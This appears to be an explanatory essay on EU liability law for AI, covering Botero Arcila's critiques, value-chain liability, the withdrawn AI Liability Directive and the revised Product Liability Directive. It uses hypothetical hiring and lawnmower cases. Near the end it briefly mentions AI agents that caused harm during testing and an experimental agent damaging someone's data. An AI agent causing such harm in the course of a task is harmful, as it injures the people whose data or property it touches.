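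Explanations after the event look like a weaker remedy. Botero Arcila herself notes that some systems may be inscrutable even to their developers, and a defendant will choose the explanation that suits it. Hacker's alternative avoids the problem by letting courts presume a defect or fault, along with causation, for systems that are not high-risk. The company would then bear the cost of its system's opacity. The Commission's product liability proposal already allowed similar presumptions where technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the claimant had shown that a defect was likely. The draft gives this provision too little weight, so its criticism applies more strongly to the AI Liability Directive than to the product liability proposal.

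### When the AI only advises

The preamble to the AI Liability Directive excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice, which a person then assessed before acting. The Commission reasoned that the victim could trace the damage to that person's decision as easily as if no AI had been involved.

This is convincing for a doctor who examines a scan, considers a program's output and can give her own reasons for the diagnosis. It is much less convincing for the Dutch civil servants, who saw a high score but not the reasons for it. Their review would probably have put the benefits system outside the directive, and similar review might have excluded other programs that rank people for schools, jobs or public services. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the exclusion could have removed many of the cases the directive was meant to cover.

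Botero Arcila also points out that, to show a supervisor didn't really decide, a victim needs documents about how the supervisor and the system worked together. But a court can order their disclosure only if the directive applies, which depends on whether the supervisor really decided. Designers would also have a reason to keep a person in apparent control, even where a more automated system would be safer. She proposes deleting the exclusion or, at least, applying the disclosure rules despite it.

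The Commission has since taken a more demanding view of supervision in its 2026 draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Under the guidelines, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes them, a high-risk system stays high-risk if the person added to supervise it cannot in fact overturn its output. This test would have suited the liability directive better than asking whether the AI merely gave advice.

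In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) make an economic argument for keeping supervisors responsible. They model a manufacturer that chooses an AI system's accuracy and price, and a user who decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own assessment. If the user judges the system's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is the best rule. This makes sense because a buyer who pays for mistakes will pay more for a system that makes fewer. If she overestimates its accuracy, shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can improve the outcome. Who should be liable therefore depends on how common automation bias is in a given job, and the research Botero Arcila cites suggests that time pressure and complex tasks make it worse.

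Some scholars would go further than she does. In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), Tschider proposes moving liability from a system's supervisors to people outside the loop. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), Kretschmer and colleagues criticise the AI Act's reliance on human oversight and want AI to be regulated mainly through liability.

Botero Arcila's remedy, deleting the exclusion, is more modest and easier to defend. The directive covered claims against users as well as developers, so a careless supervisor or employer could still have been held liable. The change would also have given the victim a way to find out whether the supervisor had a real choice.

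### Infringements without proven damage

Even a victim with good evidence may have no damage that a court will compensate. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political affinities so it could sell addresses for targeted advertising. A man who had not consented learned that the postal service had linked him to a particular party. He claimed €1,000 for the great upset and feeling of exposure he said this had caused him. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a breach of data protection law does not by itself create a right to compensation. A claimant must also show that the breach caused damage, which need not be financial.

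Botero Arcila finds it paradoxical that the AI Liability Directive aimed partly to help people enforce their fundamental rights, yet its easier rules of proof were useful only to those who could show damage. Other laws let a court or authority stop a practice without proof of damage, but they lack the directive's tools for dealing with opaque systems. She also notes that the rules on non-financial damage vary between countries and that awards can be small. In 2014 a Barcelona court awarded €8,000 to someone who had claimed more than €2 million from Google over links to old information.

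The Austrian ruling is somewhat more favorable to claimants than her account suggests. The Court also held that national law may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness, so genuine distress can be enough. Claimants still cannot recover compensation for the infringement alone. This is sound because compensation is supposed to make up for a loss, while fines and injunctions can deal with unlawful conduct that has not caused one.

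Botero Arcila accepts this division and does not ask courts to award damages where there is no damage. She proposes extending some of the directive's procedural rules to laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. Disclosure would probably add more than new presumptions, because EU anti-discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to obtain from an opaque system. With a right to disclosure, a Dutch parent might have learned well before 2019 that nationality affected the risk score, and could have asked a court to stop its use without first proving the damage caused by the discrimination.

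## Liability along the AI value chain and the change in EU law

The Gauss case involved only a carmaker and a driver, but many AI systems involve more parties. In April 2025 Botero Arcila examined liability for such systems in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, a report for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The value chain is the succession of companies that supply data, models, applications and services for one AI system. When such a system causes harm, the victim may not know what each company should have done, and several of them may have made mistakes. She adds that the opacity and technical complexity of AI make this worse, in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's notice *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025).

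Mozilla (2025) calls this the "problem of many hands" in its summary of the report. Botero Arcila asks lawmakers to decide three things: which liability regime to use, how the companies in the chain should share liability, and whether and how to correct the imbalance of information between companies and claimants. The third decision can make the other two ineffective, because the right to sue several companies is of little use to a claimant who can't find out what any of them did.

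She proposes fault-based liability as the default. Companies along the chain would share responsibility if a claimant could show fault, and the law would ease or shift the burden of proof and improve access to evidence. In some cases, she would want courts and regulators to apply a stricter regime, such as product liability. Where risk regulation already exists, she wants lawmakers to consider how the liability rules interact with it.

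That leaves open how much each company should pay. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), a *Journal of Tort Law* article with the same main title, Botero Arcila looks for guidance in the law on suppliers of raw materials and components. She divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower task) and implementation. She would have courts consider each company's expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of use, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks, and how far each company took part in the harmful outcome.

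A supplier of sound steel isn't usually liable when a customer makes a badly designed ladder from it. A model developer has a weaker claim to the same treatment, because a ladder maker can test steel and look up its properties, while a company that builds on a language model can't easily find out everything the model has learned.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model. A software company fine-tunes it on ten years of hiring decisions and sells the result as a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer buys the tool, and its recruiter interviews only the top twenty. Ana, who spent two years at home with her children, comes 85th. The tool has learned to mark applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among women and do little to predict who would do this job well.

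The developer knows how it trained the model and the results of its tests, but it may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring. The software company knows the hiring data, and could have compared the scores of CVs that were identical except for a career break. The employer sees who applied and who got an interview, but not the reasons for the ranking, and Ana knows only that she didn't get an interview.

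Under Botero Arcila's factors, the software company looks most responsible because it chose the data, knew the purpose and could have corrected the tool for every customer at once. Testing and correcting the tool might cost the company €40,000, while 200 employers would have to spend €3,000 each, or €600,000 in total, to find the same fault. The employer should still pay a share if it ignored a warning or failed to notice that almost nobody with a career break reached an interview. If a court put Ana's loss at €10,000 and held the software company 70 percent responsible, the company would owe €7,000 and the employer €3,000. The developer would probably owe nothing, unless it had promoted the model for recruitment or kept quiet about tests that revealed this bias.

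All of this depends on Ana being able to get the evidence. A court following Botero Arcila's approach might, for instance, order the software company to disclose its tests and presume it was careless if it refused.

More autonomous systems would make Ana's task harder. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents, which pursue complex goals with little supervision, widen the gaps in knowledge between model developers, the companies that build systems on their models, and users. If the tool searched for candidates online and wrote to them by itself, even the software company might struggle to work out why the tool had passed over Ana.

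### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have helped someone in Ana's position with a claim against the software company. But on 11 February 2025, seven weeks before the Mozilla report appeared, the European Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) records the Commission's reason as "no foreseeable agreement". Lexis+ reported Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič's explanation that some proposals had been stuck for years and seemed unlikely to progress. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and made it official on 6 October with a notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

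France led serious opposition to the proposal among the member states, according to *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025). It questioned whether the directive was necessary when national liability law already existed, and warned in 2024 that it might "do more harm than good". Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said that they had no comparable procedure for disclosing evidence early. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic but found the text too complex. In May 2025 the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*.

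The complexity objection is a good one, and Botero Arcila's analysis supports it. Before seeing any documents, a claimant might have had to argue over whether a system was high-risk and whether a person had really assessed its advice. Czechia's objection that no court cases showed a need for the law is weaker, because the absence of such cases could mean either that existing law works well or that people like Ana never get enough evidence to sue.

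Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies. In April 2025 he and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei told the Commission in a letter that negotiators had left important safeguards out of the AI Act because the liability directive was supposed to provide them. If they were right, victims were left without those safeguards in either law.

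Both sides also claimed to be preventing a patchwork of national rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have caused fragmentation, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some support, because the directive set only minimum rules and let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants. Nannini replies that its withdrawal leaves companies with 27 national systems, which is hardest on start-ups that can't afford lawyers in each country.

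Both arguments are overstated. The withdrawal preserved differences between national fault rules that existed before 2022. The directive would have left most of them in place while adding a common minimum on evidence. Nannini's point about start-ups is plausible, but it comes from a conceptual policy analysis, so the size of the burden is uncertain.

### The final Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt the other 2022 proposal, the revised Product Liability Directive, as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products launched that day covered by neither directive until a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

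The new law covers value chains in some detail. Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower that uses a start-up's software to recognise obstacles. After an update, the mower stops recognising bare feet in long grass and injures a neighbour, who loses €30,000 in medical costs and earnings.

The neighbour can claim the full €30,000 from the mower company, which is liable for the components it builds into its mowers. She can also claim it from the start-up if its software made the mower defective. Whichever company pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. However, the mower company can't recover from the start-up if the start-up was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market and their contract waived that right. Neither company can use its terms and conditions to avoid liability to the neighbour.

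The mower company can't avoid liability by proving that the mower was safe on the day of sale, because it controls the updates. The same would apply if it had failed to supply an update needed to keep the mower safe. It could still argue that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect during the time it controlled the mower. That defence is attractive to AI companies because learning systems can behave in ways nobody predicted, but it depends on the objective state of knowledge, so it won't help a company that didn't test its product. EU countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular products in the public interest.

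The start-up has its own defence if the defect came from the mower's design or the mower company's instructions. This fits Botero Arcila's argument that a component supplier's liability should depend on its role in the outcome. The directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. Fine-tuning someone else's model could count as substantial modification if it changed the model's purpose and increased the risk. The company is not liable if the defect relates to a part it didn't affect, but fine-tuning can alter a model throughout, so it may be hard to tell which parts were unaffected.

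Open-source developers are exempt if they develop or supply free software outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had written the obstacle software, the neighbour couldn't sue them under the directive, but the mower company would still be liable for using it. A company that gives away a model as part of its business doesn't qualify merely because the model is free. This division seems fair, since the volunteers may not have known that anyone would put their code in a lawnmower.

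The final rules on disclosure and presumptions largely follow the 2022 proposal. A court can require either side to present its evidence in an understandable form. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants, and courts must consider trade secrets. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

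How well this works will depend partly on national parliaments, because a claimant cannot rely on a directive against a company until national legislation implements it. By August 2026, according to an updated version of LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, while Germany, the Netherlands and six other states had published bills. Differences were already appearing, for example over non-financial damage, which the directive covers only as far as national law allows. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

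### Botero Arcila's criticisms under the new law

Botero Arcila objected that the AI Liability Directive would let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems. The final Product Liability Directive resolves this problem for the harms it covers, because it keeps the disclosure rule from its own proposal, which applies to all products, along with the presumptions that can help when a company has few records. For other harms, EU law now has no special disclosure rule even for high-risk systems, so the inequality she criticised has ended only because victims of those systems lost their extra protection.

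Her criticism of the exclusion for AI that only advises a person no longer applies, because the proposal was withdrawn. The Product Liability Directive has no such exclusion, and it partly achieves what she wanted by providing that a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defective program misses a fracture and a tired doctor accepts the result, the patient can recover the full loss from the program's maker, who may then have a claim against the doctor or the hospital under national law.

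Her objection about fundamental rights still applies, because the final directive covers the same broad kinds of damage as the proposal, and a lost chance of a job isn't among them. Ana's distress would count only if it amounted to a medically recognised injury. Ana could sue the employer under anti-discrimination law, but the directive gives her no right to see the software company's tests.

The AI Act will not fill this gap soon. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The earlier date applies to hiring tools, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The delay also weakens liability claims, because until the duties apply, claimants can't use a breach of them to show a defect or carelessness,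 and a company may not have produced records that would support a claim.

### Should one company pay?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, offers a different answer to the many-hands problem. It recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study finds that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal deals adequately with these systems. In 2020, Parliament had already asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

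If a single company were responsible, Ana would not have to find out who was careless. Botero Arcila's default rewards each company for taking care, but a claimant must still establish fault somewhere in the chain, even with help from presumptions. One way to combine the two ideas is for one company to pay the victim and then recover the money from those at fault, much as in the lawnmower case. The main risk is that a small software company may have to accept a contract in which a large model developer refuses to reimburse it.

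Strict liability is also more complicated for hiring than for physical injuries, such as a foot cut by a lawnmower, because a hiring tool is supposed to turn most applicants down. Ana would still have to show that her rejection was discriminatory, which would require evidence about the ranking. Disclosure therefore seems to matter more for her than the choice between fault-based and strict liability.

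The debate resumed in autumn 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed calls for liability rules to incidents with AI agents, some of which caused harm during testing. These cases show another limit of the Product Liability Directive, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company whose experimental agent damages someone's data might rely on that defence.

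Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that parties in the Parliament's political centre disagree about bringing AI liability rules back. A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes at home. The comparison is good politics, but it doesn't address the gap in the law. The revised directive already treats defective software much like a defective charger, while leaving out people with claims like Ana's.

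### AI diffusion and economic development

Botero Arcila's current research combines AI liability with the law and policy of AI and economic development. According to her Berkman Klein Center profile, she is interested in how legal systems can help new technologies spread safely and fairly across different institutional settings while supporting sustainable growth. She also works regularly with the World Bank on data governance. The newest publication on the profile is the Mozilla report of April 2025, so her development research is so far easier to describe by its questions than by its findings.

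Her liability proposals rely on courts that can order and understand technical evidence, and on claimants who can afford to sue. Where courts are slow or lawyers expensive, a right to disclosure may achieve little, and a regulator that can inspect a system before it hurts anyone may protect people better. But regulators need money and expertise too. A country that copies the EU's rules but has neither could make AI harder for local companies to adopt without making it much safer.
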